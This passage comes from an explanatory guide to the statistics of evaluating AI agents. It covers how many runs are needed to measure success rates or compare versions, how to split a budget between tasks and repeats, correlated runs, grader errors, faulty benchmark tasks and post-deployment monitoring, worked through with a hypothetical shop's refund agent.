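Such a program is also much faster to test than an agent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), researchers had AI agents write 69 versions of the same program, and 48 of them passed all 200 cases in an acceptance test. A program that passes 200 cases could still have a failure rate of 1.5%, so the researchers ran each of the 48 on a million more inputs. The shop's computer could compare two account numbers a million times in a few seconds.

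## How many runs measure an average or compare two agents

The number of runs needed to measure an agent's average success rate, or to compare a new version with the old one, depends on how much the score could change by chance, not on a failure limit. An agent can get different results on the same task, and a different set of tasks would have given a different score.

### How much a score changes when the agent repeats the test

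Bjarnason and colleagues at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm tested three open coding models, each with two harnesses and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations for ten rounds, with every round covering the same 500 software-repair tasks once, for 60,000 runs in all. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. An agent built on Qwen3-32B solved 21.4% of the tasks in one round and 26.4% in another, although nobody had changed anything.

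The standard deviation of the score from round to round ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The paper's summary puts it above 1.5 points even at temperature zero, but in the detailed results only three of the six combinations at that setting exceeded 1.5. The other three were at 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5. Still, no agent's score varied less at temperature zero than at its usual temperature.

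With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two rounds of the same agent will differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. A developer who tests an old and a new version once each and sees the score rise from 31% to 33% has therefore learned very little. Larger differences are easier to believe. With one harness, the model DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its usual temperature and 20.4% at temperature zero, a difference too large to be luck. The same change in temperature moved Devstral-2's average by 0.3 points, which could easily be luck.

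### The power calculation

A power calculation gives the number of rounds needed to detect a gap of a chosen size. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score from one round, Δ the true gap between two agents, and n the number of rounds for each agent.

1. The average of n rounds has a variance of σ²/n. The difference between two such averages has twice that variance, so its standard deviation is σ√(2/n).
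2. Two equally good agents will show a gap of more than 1.96 of these standard deviations only 5% of the time. The evaluator calls a gap real if it is larger than that.
3. The measured gap will fall more than 0.84 standard deviations below the true gap 20% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap, the evaluator therefore needs Δ to be at least 1.96 + 0.84 standard deviations.

Setting Δ = (1.96 + 0.84)σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives

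n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/Δ², or about 15.7σ²/Δ².

With σ = 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gap takes 15.7 × 2.25/4 = 8.8, or 9 rounds per agent. Detecting a 1-point gap takes 36 rounds per agent, because halving the gap quadruples the number of rounds needed.

| Gap to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 rounds | 36 rounds | 51 rounds |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
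| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each round is 500 runs, so 9 rounds take 4,500 runs per agent and 36 rounds take 18,000. If an evaluator can run only one round per agent, the smallest gap they have an 80% chance of detecting is about 6 points.

An 80% chance of detecting a real improvement still means missing one in five. Raising the chance to 95% takes 15 rounds instead of 9 for a 2-point gap. The formula also assumes that the evaluator already knows σ. An evaluator who has to estimate σ from the same rounds needs about 10 instead of 9 for an 80% chance, and can't estimate it from a single round.

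The shop shouldn't copy the figure of nine rounds, because σ depends on the number of tasks. Good and bad luck on single tasks mostly cancels out over 500 tasks. With 50 similar tasks, σ would be about 4.7 points, and detecting a 2-point gap would take 89 rounds. Both cases take about the same total, roughly 4,400 runs per agent.

### Run noise and differences between tasks

Even with unlimited rounds, the KTH calculation would only show which agent is better at those 500 tasks. The shop's customers will make requests that are not in the test, so the shop also has to account for the uncertainty from its choice of tasks.

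Suppose the shop draws M tasks at random from the requests it expects, and runs each one N times. Two further quantities describe the agent:

- Each task has its own true success rate p. The variance of p from task to task is τ², the between-task variation.
- A single run of a task with success rate p has a variance of p(1 − p). The average of this over all tasks is q, the run noise.

The success rate measured on one task differs from the overall average partly because the task is easier or harder than most (τ²) and partly because N runs measure it imperfectly (q/N). The average over M independent tasks has a variance M times smaller than that of one task:

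Var = (τ² + q/N)/M.

The square root of this is the standard error. The true average is within about two standard errors of the measured one 95% of the time. More runs of the same tasks reduce only q/N, while more tasks reduce both parts.

If every task had the same success rate, τ² would be zero, and 20 runs of one task would be as good as one run of each of 20 tasks. If the agent always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the others, q would be zero, and repeating a task would add no information.

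### Dividing a budget of 400 runs

Suppose the shop can do 400 refund runs, and the agent's success rates across tasks are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Then τ² is 1/12, or 0.083, and q is 1/6, or 0.167. With 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the variance is (0.083 + 0.167/20)/20 = 0.0046, and the standard error is 0.068, or 6.8 percentage points.

| Tasks × runs of each | Standard error for all refund requests | Standard error for these tasks only |
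|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 0.068 | 0.020 |
| 100 × 4 | 0.035 | 0.020 |
| 400 × 1 | 0.025 | 0.020 |

For the same total number of runs, the 95% range around the measured average is about 13 points on either side with 20 tasks and about 5 points with 400. If the shop did another 400 runs on the same 20 tasks, the standard error would fall only from 0.068 to 0.066. Doing those runs on 20 new tasks instead would reduce it to 0.048.

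Real agents can be this uneven. Milletarì and Kundu report that Qwen3.8-27B averaged 48% on the 104 bank support tasks, with a standard error of 3.0 points. With 20 runs of each task, those figures imply a τ² of about 0.085 and a q of about 0.16, almost the same as in the example.

The last column of the table is for the narrower question of how well the agent does on exactly these tasks. Because the tasks are fixed, the variance has no τ² term and equals q/(NM). It depends only on the total number of runs, so how they are split makes no difference. The KTH figures are also for a fixed set of tasks, with σ² equal to q/M.

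The shop sometimes needs a claim about fixed tasks, for example to check that an update still handles the 20 kinds of refund that cause the most complaints. That claim is unsuitable for predicting next year's share of correct refunds. Many benchmark scores are published without an explanation of whether their error bars cover only the tested tasks or also new ones, and the two kinds of error bar can differ by a factor of three.

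### Why pooling the runs gives the wrong error

Treating 20 runs of each of 20 tasks as 400 separate tasks is an easy mistake, and it makes the standard error too small. Milletarì and Kundu simulated tasks with success rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and measured an average of 48%. Pooling all 400 runs gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, but grouping them by task gave 7.3, which is 2.9 times as large. The gap grows with more runs per task. At 100 runs per task, the pooled standard error would be about 1.1 points, while the correct one would still be about 6.5.

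The shop can avoid the mistake without special software by working out the success rate on each task, taking the standard deviation of those M rates, and dividing it by √M. The result includes both differences between tasks and run noise, because both affect the M rates. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends the same procedure and notes that Inspect, an open-source testing framework, already follows it when an evaluator asks for several runs of each question.

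Pooling can also make the error look too large. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested 16 models on 99 recent problems from the programming practice site LeetCode, running each problem five times under each of two prompts. The pooled interval was half as wide as it should have been for claims about new problems, but twice as wide as it should have been for claims about those 99. It was too wide for the 99 because pooling treats lasting differences in difficulty between problems as luck. With correct intervals for new problems, the researchers couldn't tell the two models apart in 12 of the 15 neighboring pairs in their ranking.

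### When new tasks are expensive

One run per task looks best in the table of 400 runs, and it is best if new tasks take no work to create. That might be true for the shop if it has thousands of old refund requests with a correct result on file. More often, somebody has to write the customer's script, set up the database and check which refund the policy allows.

Suppose each new task costs c and each run costs r. A test with M tasks and N runs of each then costs M(c + Nr). Multiplying this cost by the variance removes M and leaves

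(τ² + q/N)(c + Nr) = τ²c + qr + Nτ²r + qc/N.

The first two terms don't depend on N. The third grows with N and the fourth shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

N = √((c/r) × (q/τ²)).

The shop can estimate q and τ² with a small pilot. Suppose it tries 30 refund tasks three times each, and the agent succeeds in all three runs on 15 tasks, two runs on 6, one run on 4 and none on 5. To estimate q, the shop multiplies each task's observed success rate by one minus that rate and by N/(N − 1), then averages over the 30 tasks. The 20 tasks with three identical results contribute 0 and the 10 mixed ones contribute 1/3 each, so q is 0.111. The variance of the 30 observed rates is 0.149. Subtracting the part due to run noise, which is q/3 or 0.037, leaves 0.112 for τ².

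If a new task takes $50 of staff time and a run costs $2, the best number of runs per task is √(25 × 0.111/0.112), or about 5. With $3,000, the shop could choose among these tests:

| Runs per task | Tasks it can afford | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 6.3 points |
| 3 | 53 | 5.3 points |
| 5 | 50 | 5.2 points |
| 10 | 42 | 5.4 points |
| 20 | 33 | 6.0 points |

Three to ten runs are nearly as good as five, so the cost estimates can be rough. Zhou and colleagues also found that the exact number makes little difference. On their benchmark, repetition becomes worthwhile when a new problem costs about 3.5 times as much as a run, and five runs are ideal when it costs about 88 times as much. If a new problem actually cost ten times that, five runs would give an interval only 1.3% wider than the ideal number would.

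The pilot needs only two or three runs of each task. With one run, you can't tell whether a failure came from a hard task or bad luck. With two, q is half the share of tasks on which the runs disagree. When Zhou and colleagues estimated q/τ² from two or three runs on half their problems and compared it with the other half, they were off by about 0.2 on average, for a quantity that was typically 0.34. Such rough estimates are usually good enough for choosing N because the cost curve is so flat.

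### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

To find out whether a new version of the agent is better, the shop should give both versions the same tasks, which is called a paired comparison. A hard task then lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out of the difference. The shop subtracts the old version's success rate from the new version's on each task, averages the M differences, and divides their standard deviation by √M to get the average's standard error.

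Pairing helps more when the two agents tend to do well and badly on the same tasks. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' question scores on popular benchmarks. If the two agents' scores vary about equally from task to task, pairing multiplies the standard error by √(1 − correlation). At a correlation of 0.5, pairing cuts the standard error by 29%, as much as doubling the number of tasks would.

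Two versions of one agent are likely to be more alike than two competing models. Suppose both have success rates spread roughly evenly from 0 to 1, but on any single task the true difference between them is usually small, with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 400 runs for each version, the standard errors of the difference are:

| Tasks × runs of each | Different tasks for each version | Same tasks for both |
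|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 0.096 | 0.037 |
| 100 × 4 | 0.050 | 0.031 |
| 400 × 1 | 0.035 | 0.029 |

Pairing helps most when there are few tasks. It also means the shop should spend more of its budget on repeated runs of each task, because most of the variation left after the subtraction is run noise. In the formula for N, the variance of the true differences, here 0.01, replaces τ². With the pilot's q and the same costs, the best number of runs per task rises from 5 to about 17.

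When each version has only one run per task, McNemar's test does the same job by counting. Suppose that on 100 tasks both versions succeed on 52 and both fail on 23. Only the new version succeeds on 18, and only the old one on 7. The 75 tasks on which they agree say nothing about which is better. As Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, explain, the test statistic is

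(|18 − 7| − 1)²/(18 + 7) = 4.0.

If the versions were equally good, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so this is reasonable evidence that the new version is better. If the shop ignored the pairing and compared 70 successes in 100 with 59 in 100, the difference would be only 1.6 standard errors, and the result would be unclear.

Even a paired result may apply only to the tasks in the test. Milletarì and Kundu report that Qwen3.8-27B gained 14.5 points on the bank support tasks after extra training, with a standard error of only 1.2 points. Run-to-run noise alone would give an error of about that size, so the result shows only that the model improved on those 104 tasks. Treating the two results as separate samples of all bank support work gives a standard error of about 4.5 points. The standard error for new bank support tasks presumably lies between the two, depending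 on how much the improvement varied from task to task. A gain of 14.5 points is clear with either standard error, but a gain of 4 points would be clear only with the smaller one.

### Why published run counts differ

Published answers range from two runs to more than a hundred, mainly because researchers ask different questions. The highest counts come from *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026), which ran coding agents 52 times each on a single task.

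| Study | What the runs have to establish | Runs of each task |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | How much noise comes from runs and how much from problems | 2 to 3 |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | A 2-point gap on 500 fixed tasks | 9 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | A stable intraclass correlation | 8 to 16, or 32 and more |
| Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | The widest observed gap between two agents on one task | 39 to 113 |

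The intraclass correlation is the share of all the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = τ²/(τ² + q).

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1 if each task gives the same result on every run and 0 if all tasks are equally hard. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, 64 times on each of the 165 GAIA questions. On the hardest level, GPT-4o succeeded 6.6% of the time with an ICC of 0.30, which means that about 70% of the variation came from differences between runs of the same question. GPT-5 succeeded 44% of the time with an ICC of 0.63. The ICC estimates settled after 8 to 16 runs on the two easier levels and after about 32 on the hardest.

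Much of that slow settling comes from the formula they used. They took the variance of the measured task rates as τ², without subtracting the run noise q/N that it contains. The estimate therefore starts too high and falls as N grows. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, it was 0.43 with two runs, 0.34 with eight and 0.30 with 64. Run noise alone would raise the estimate to about 0.35 with eight runs. Zhou and colleagues subtract the noise first, which is one reason two or three runs are enough for them.

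An improvement in accuracy can be trustworthy even if the ICC doesn't rise, contrary to another claim by Mustahsan and colleagues, because the ICC doesn't measure how good an agent is. If the shop's agent went from evenly spread success rates to 95% on every task, it would be far better, but its ICC would fall from 0.33 to 0. An agent that always fails on gift cards and never on anything else has an ICC of 1. In their own results on FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts from several documents, GPT-5 with search had the highest accuracy of eight set-ups, 77%, and the lowest ICC, 0.50. The ICC is still useful for planning a test, because q/τ² equals (1 − ICC)/ICC.

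Zhou and colleagues used the same quantities to calculate how much repeated runs could reduce the variance. Going from one run per task to infinitely many reduces it from (τ² + q)/M to τ²/M, a factor of 1 + q/τ². Among the 14 models with comparable settings, the median factor was 1.34 and the highest was 1.71. Unlimited repetition would therefore narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. The gain is small because, on about 80% of the problems, the models either passed all five runs or failed all five.

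Those were single answers at a low temperature of 0.3, with no tools and no simulated customer, so repetition may narrow the interval more for agents. Milletarì and Kundu's averages and standard errors for Qwen3.8-27B imply that repeating each task without limit could narrow the interval by about 16% on retail tasks and about 40% on bank support. A shop that relied on the LeetCode result would run some of its tasks too few times.

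Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's question concerned one job, so they could not add more tasks. Each agent rewrote a program that predicts whether a US flight will leave late, to improve its predictions. The score was the chance that the finished program would rank a late flight above an on-time one. The researchers tested three agents, each with the same two models, in 312 runs. Among runs that followed the task's data rules, the average scores of the best and worst of the six combinations differed by 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between identical runs of one combination. When they compared two agents on the same model by the average of three runs each, the weaker agent scored higher 28% to 44% of the time.

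After the experiment, the researchers calculated how many runs it would take to detect gaps as large as those they had observed. They used nearly the same formula as Bjarnason and colleagues, with 15.7 rounded up to 16. Their counts are higher because the gaps were small compared with the noise between runs, and because they had only one task, so the noise could not average out across tasks. Detecting the widest gap between agents would take 39 runs of each agent on one model and 113 on another. These counts are probably too low, because the researchers chose the widest gaps after seeing the results.

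Making three attempts and keeping the best one that followed the rules raised the median score by 0.0081, almost as much as the average gain of 0.0091 from using a larger model. A team that can check the finished work may therefore get a good program from three attempts without learning which agent is better.

More runs on that data would also not have shown how the programs would do in another year. The 52 runs gave a precise answer about one task, and the following year's flights were in effect a second task. On those flights, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the original code, and the larger model's advantage shrank from 0.87 to 0.44 standard deviations.

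### When to add tasks and when to add runs

To support a claim about future requests, the shop should add tasks as long as it can find realistic ones at a reasonable cost. The number of runs per task, N, should be √((c/r) × (q/τ²)), but at least two if the shop still needs to estimate q and τ². The shop should stop repeating tasks once N reaches about five times q/τ², because even unlimited further runs would narrow the confidence interval by less than 9%. That limit is about 5 runs per task with the pilot's figures, 10 if success rates are spread evenly, and 2 for the median model in the LeetCode study.

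More runs are a better choice than new tasks when the claim concerns only the tasks in the test, when the shop has run out of realistic tasks, or when it is comparing two similar versions on the same tasks. In the last case, the shop should replace τ² in both rules with the variance of the true differences between the versions. It can estimate this by subtracting the run noise of both versions (2q/N if their noise is similar) from the variance of the measured differences. If almost nothing is left, the same tasks are hard for both versions, and extra runs of the old tasks will separate them about as well as new tasks would.

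## When repeated runs are weaker evidence than their number suggests

The calculations so far assume that runs are independent, correctly graded, and representative of the agent's real work. Few tests fully meet these conditions, and a large number of runs can make the problem easy to miss.

### Runs that share a cause

Suppose the shop makes its 59 refund runs in one afternoon and none fail, but on 5% of days the payment service is so slow that the agent gets every refund wrong. That fault alone is enough to reach the shop's 5% failure limit, yet the shop has a 95% chance of testing on a good day and missing it. Making 5,900 runs the same afternoon would not lower that chance. Making one run on each of 59 days would lower it to 0.95^59, or 4.8%.

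*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists other things that can link results in this way, including a shared cache, a shared route through the provider's servers and a shared copy of the documents the model searches. It treats independence as an assumption that evaluators have to justify, however many tests they count.

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, describe two shared causes that affected the pilot for their study of long tasks. Three models on free plans used up their daily request allowance after the short tasks and before the long ones, which inflated their success rates by up to 15%. Had the tasks been in random order, the allowance would have cut off a mix of short and long ones. Two other models depended on a single provider that was unavailable throughout. A shared cause can therefore raise an agent's measured success rate as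 well as lower it.

Most shared causes are weaker than a total outage. The correlation ρ between runs in the same batch measures how strongly a shared cause affects their results. It is 0 if the runs are independent and 1 if all runs in a batch always have the same result. If the agent fails on 5% of runs and ρ is 0.1, then given that one run has failed, the probability that any other run in that batch fails is 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95, or 14.5%.

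Each run in a batch of m is correlated with m − 1 others, which makes the variance of the average 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as it would be for independent runs. So n runs are worth only as much as

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 300 runs in 10 daily batches of 30 and ρ = 0.1, this effective number is 300/3.9, or about 77. If all 300 runs succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3.8% instead of 1%. (The formula is exact for the error of an average, but only a rough guide for a zero-failure test.)

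| How the shop spreads 300 runs | Effective number, ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days × 30 runs | 233 | 77 | 19 |
| 30 days × 10 runs | 275 | 158 | 55 |
| 100 days × 3 runs | 294 | 250 | 150 |

Adding runs to the same ten days soon stops helping. At ρ = 0.1, their effective number can never exceed 100.

The shop can estimate ρ from the number of failures in each batch. Suppose it tests 30 randomly chosen drafts on each of ten days and counts 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 10 failures. The average is 3, a failure rate of 10%. If the runs were independent, the variance of the daily count would be 30 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 2.7. The actual variance is 10.4, which is 3.9 times as large, so 1 + 29ρ = 3.9 and ρ is 0.1. With ten days of independent runs, this ratio would exceed 1.9 only about 5% of the time.

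A test without failures can't be used to estimate ρ, because every batch has zero failures. For refunds and deletions, the shop therefore has to spread the runs over different days and hours before it knows whether timing matters, and record the date, server and tool versions for each run. To estimate the error of an average, it can repeatedly draw ten of its test days at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the average each time to see how much it varies. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a study of how agents cope with broken tools, resamples tasks instead of days, because its runs repeat the same 24 tasks.

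### Why shared variation raises pass^k

Suppose every run of an agent updates the stock list correctly on nine days out of ten, and every run fails on the tenth. Its average success rate is 90%. If runs were independent, eight would all succeed with probability 0.9^8, or 43%. But eight runs on the same randomly chosen day all succeed with probability 90%, because they all have the same outcome.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves the general rule. If the success probability p varies with a hidden condition that the runs share, the true pass^k is the average of p^k. This is at least as large as (the average of p)^k, because p^k rises more and more steeply as p increases, so good days add more than bad days take away. The two are equal only if p never varies. Shared variation lowers pass@k instead. On a bad day all eight attempts fail, so the overall chance of at least one success is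 90% instead of almost 100%.

The shop's stock update runs on eight different nights. If bad days come at random, there is a 43% chance that all eight updates are correct. Testing the agent on a single day would make it look twice as reliable.

The paper suggests checking quickly for links between runs by comparing the measured pass^k with the average success rate raised to the power k, but it tests this only on simulated runs. Across a set of tasks, the two numbers will nearly always differ even if the runs aren't linked, because some tasks are harder than others. Differences in difficulty could explain the whole gap in the GPT-4o results that Yao and colleagues reported.

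To look for shared causes, the shop should compare pairs of runs of the same task. For the agent with one bad day in ten, both runs succeed 90% of the time when they are on the same day and 81% of the time when they are on different days. If both runs succeed no more often in same-day pairs than in other pairs, the day probably doesn't matter.

### What tests of independence have found

Khanal and colleagues set out to test independence by running ten open models on 396 tasks of different lengths, three times each, with two harnesses. They report "systematic violations", but their evidence is about steps within a run, not repeated runs. If every step fails independently at the same rate, an agent's success rate on a task four times as long should be its short-task rate to the fourth power. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which predicts 33.0% on long ones, but it succeeded on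 22.2%. Mistral Nemo's predicted rate on medium tasks was 28.6%, and its actual rate was 12.1%.

It seems more likely that longer tasks had harder steps, or more steps than the prediction assumed. The researchers sorted tasks by how long a person would need, and they note that an hour of document work may take an agent 4 to 8 tool calls, while an hour of programming takes 15 to 25. Their own explanation is that a confused agent tends to stay confused, so one error leads to more. That would have the opposite effect, because if errors cluster and the error rate per step stays the same, more runs finish without any error, just as concentrating failures on bad days raises pass^k. It is also hard to explain by errors building up why Qwen3 30B did better on very long tasks (34.3%) than on long ones.

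*Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) tests repeated passes more directly, but with single questions instead of agent tasks. On questions that a model got right only some of the time, the number of correct answers per pass had a variance of 0.61 to 1.09 times what independent draws predict. This gives no sign that the model did better overall on some passes than on others. In three experiments with shared random seeds or prompts, however, a different test rejected independence. The effect of the shared seed cancelled out in the total, so the count of correct answers could not have revealed it.

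For agents that depend on live tools, neither result settles the matter. The shop's own daily counts are better evidence.

### Failures the grader misses

If a grader overlooks some failures, the agent looks safer than it is. In the 59-run test, a clean result shows that failures the grader would catch occur in less than 5% of runs. If the grader misses one failure in five, the true rate could be as high as 5%/0.8, or 6.25%. To show that the true rate is below 5%, the shop has to show that failures the grader would catch occur in less than 4% of runs, which takes 74 clean runs.

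The shop also has to show that the grader misses no more than one in five failures. It can collect runs that a person has confirmed as failures and count how many the grader catches. If the grader catches all 14 of 14, its miss rate is below 20% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation that gave 14 runs for drafts. Each of the two claims has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined claim has up to a 10% chance. The 14 failures should include subtle ones, such as a refund to the right customer for the wrong lamp.

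False alarms, where the grader rejects a good run, make the agent look less reliable than it is. If the grader rejects 2% of good runs, even a perfect agent has a 70% chance of failing the 59-run test. A person can easily recheck the few runs marked as failures, but if those are the only runs rechecked, every correction will raise the agent's score. The shop should therefore recheck a random sample of the successes too.

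An evaluator can separate the grader's noise from the agent's by grading the same saved runs several times and comparing the variation in those scores with the variation in scores across new runs. Both the grader and the agent add noise to the scores of new runs, so any extra variation comes from the agent.

In two published tests, the agent varied more than the grader. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated a test of one coding agent five times and attributes 60.5% of the variation in its score to whether the agent reached a formally correct result. Half of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, differences between runs were the largest source of variation even on measures judged by a language model, accounting for 40% to 80% of the total. Regrading saved runs takes little work, so the shop can check whether the agent also varies more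 than the grader in its own test.

### Faulty tasks

Suppose the shop has written a wrong answer key for 2 of its 20 refund tasks. For a perfect agent, both the average score and pass^8 will be 90%, when they should be 100%. Making 100 times as many runs will narrow the error bar but won't correct either figure.

Such faults are common. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reported errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, according to Rabanser and colleagues. If all 24 had been impossible to pass, a perfect agent would have scored 52%. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the corrected version describes tasks that had the wrong passenger details in the answer key and tasks that asked for flights on dates that had already passed. It also describes answer keys that required breaking the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a flight that was not eligible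 for cancellation, so an agent that followed the policy would fail.

When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 tasks, accuracy rose for all the agents they compared. The agents' stated confidence also matched their results better, since an agent that is sure of a correct answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency did not reliably improve, probably because an agent that fails an impossible task every time already counts as consistent.

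Auditors can disagree about how many tasks are faulty. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the benchmark, judged only 6 of 50 airline tasks and 12 of 114 retail tasks invalid and repaired them, perhaps because it used a narrower definition. Reviewers found that 101 of the 580 tasks in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which adds emotional customers, needed correction before use.

Some faults are hard to see by reading the task. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes ten email tasks in which the agent saw line breaks written as code while the answer key contained actual line breaks, so an agent that copied the text exactly failed all ten. In other tasks, the agent had to find the person with the fewest assignments, using a search tool that returned at most five results.

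The shop should therefore examine every task the agent fails in all its runs, and have a person try it with the same tools. The reviewers of τ-Emotion-Bench did this for selected tasks that every model had failed, and the person succeeded. Tasks the agent always passes also need some checking, in case the answer key marks a mistake as correct.

### Exact repeats and varied conditions

Even when a task is correct, repeating it unchanged can overstate an agent's reliability, because real customers word the same request in different ways and real tools sometimes break. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times unchanged and five times with the instructions rephrased but their meaning preserved. In further runs, they injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, or changed details such as date formats and parameter names. Most models handled the faults and changed details almost as well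 as normal conditions, but the effect of rephrasing varied widely between models.

In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on programs they had rewritten without changing their behavior, for example by renaming variables or adding code that never runs. For each of 54 repair tasks, they ran each agent 20 times on the original program and once on each of 20 rewritten versions. The success rate was up to 6.7 points lower on the rewritten versions, and the drop was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. A few tasks accounted for most of the drop. The researchers chose the changes at random, so someone searching for harmful changes would probably find larger drops.

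Their even split between exact repeats and variants gives the most precise measure of how much a change in conditions hurts. The variance of the difference is proportional to 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the numbers of runs under the two conditions, and for a fixed total it is smallest when a and b are equal. Using a new variant for every varied run also makes sense, for the same reason that running many tasks is better than running a few tasks many times. If the shop runs each of 20 refund tasks 10 times unchanged and 10 times reworded, with a run noise of 0.111 as in the earlier pilot, the standard error of the difference on those tasks is about 3.3 points, so a drop of 6.7 points would be just detectable.

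An even split would be wasteful for the 59-run refund test, which needs a different request for each run. The requests need to be in customers' own words, and tool faults need to be about as common as in real use.

Exact repeats are useful for explaining failures. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures, ran each task three times. When an agent missed a goal or broke a safety rule in one run, it did the same in at least one of the other two in 56% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. A few repeats will therefore often reproduce a failure for study, though they don't show whether the agent has a lasting fault or the task is hard.

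Rare conditions should be tested in separate runs. Suppose 1% of requests hit a tool fault, and the agent gets 2% of refunds wrong normally but 30% during a fault. The overall error rate is 2.3%, which is still within the limit. But if the agent deletes the wrong record 5% of the time during a fault, faults alone bring wrong deletions to 0.05%, five times the 0.01% limit. Even if the agent never deleted the wrong record otherwise, it would have to get at most 1% of deletions wrong during a fault to stay within the limit. Showing that takes 299 runs with the fault switched on and no wrong deletions. The shop should not pool these runs with ordinary ones, because they contain far more faults than real work does.

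| What the shop wants to know | How to use the runs |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent meets its limit | Different requests under realistic conditions |
| How much rewording or a fault hurts | Half exact repeats, half new variants of the same tasks |
| Why a task failed | Three to five exact repeats of that task |
| What happens in a rare, dangerous condition | A separate set with the condition switched on and its own limit |

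### Tests of separate steps

To find out whether an agent could carry out a dangerous task, evaluators often test its steps separately, starting the agent from a prepared state at each one. Success is the harmful outcome, so a clean result means the agent never completed a step. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with four steps and ten runs of each, taken from a 2024 test of two Gemini 1.0 models. The clean results support a risk limit of 1% over 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but over only 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress.

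The difference arises because an agent that starts again after each failure needs four successes in a row. With no successes in 40 runs, the highest success rate per step still possible at 97.5% confidence is 8.8%, if all four steps are equally hard. At that rate, the probability of four successes in a row is 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600. Such a series could begin at 166 places in 169 attempts, so the total chance is at most 166/16,600, or 1%.

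An agent that keeps its progress needs four successes, with any number of failures in between. The chance of that is 0.8% in ten attempts, 1.2% in eleven, and more than 99.9% in 169. A single checkpoint can make a large difference. If the agent keeps its progress only after the second step, the researchers' formula supports the 1% limit over 20 attempts.

The same question would arise if a fraudster had to talk the shop's agent past four checks to get a refund. He could work on them one at a time if the software saves each passed check, but he would have to get through all four in a row if a refusal clears them.

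These calculations hold only if there is no route besides the four steps and no shared cause links the attempts. If one hidden condition, such as a badly configured server, determined the outcome of every step, completing all four would be as likely as completing one, and the probability would be 8.8% instead of 1 in 16,600. The prepared states may also be harder to work from than those an agent reaches by itself. Højmark and colleagues, cited by Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, found that step-by-step estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

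### Changes after the test

A test result describes the agent as it was during the test. After a change, the shop can still use the runs whose results the change could not affect.

| Change | What to do with the old runs |
|---|---|
| New model, or an update by the provider | Start again for every kind of action |
| New instructions or a new harness | Start again for every action they could affect |
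| New version of a tool | Start again for the actions that use it |
| New refund policy | Correct the answer keys and repeat the affected tasks |
| Different mix of requests | Reweight the results by task, and test any new kinds of request |
| Corrected grader | Keep the runs and grade them again |

Changing the harness can change the results even when the model stays the same. In the tests by Mahmud and colleagues, Qwen 3.6-27B was among the models least affected by the rewritten programs with one harness and was the most affected with another.

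"Start again" means repeating the full number of runs if the shop wants to make the same claim. A small change in wording may justify giving the old runs some weight, as in the Bayesian calculation, but for permanent deletions I would not count them. The shop should also ask its provider for a fixed model version. Otherwise the model could change without anyone at the shop knowing that the old runs no longer applied.

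Test results can also become outdated even if nobody has changed the agent. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time, because companies move databases, change data formats and update software libraries around an agent, and its reliability may decline unnoticed. A new range of lamps or a busy Christmas season could have the same effect on the shop's agent.

### What monitoring adds

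Once the agent is in use, every refund is a run under real conditions. Suppose an employee checks 50 randomly chosen refunds a week, and the shop investigates whenever three or more are wrong. An agent that fails 1% of the time would trigger an investigation in about 1.4% of weeks. If its failure rate rose to 5%, it would trigger one in 46% of weeks, so the shop would usually notice within two or three weeks.

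The checked refunds also add to the evidence from the test, as long as the agent hasn't changed. Since the shop looks at the results every week, it should use the sequential score, which stays valid however often anyone checks it. Grouping the results by day will show whether real failures come in bursts.

Complaints are a poor substitute for random checks because customers complain when a refund is too small, but rarely when it is too large. Counting complaints is therefore like using a grader that always misses the same kind of failure.

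Checks should focus on the agent's changes to the database, which are also the easiest to log. Cuadron and colleagues found that each additional departure from the correct course at a step that changes something cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks.

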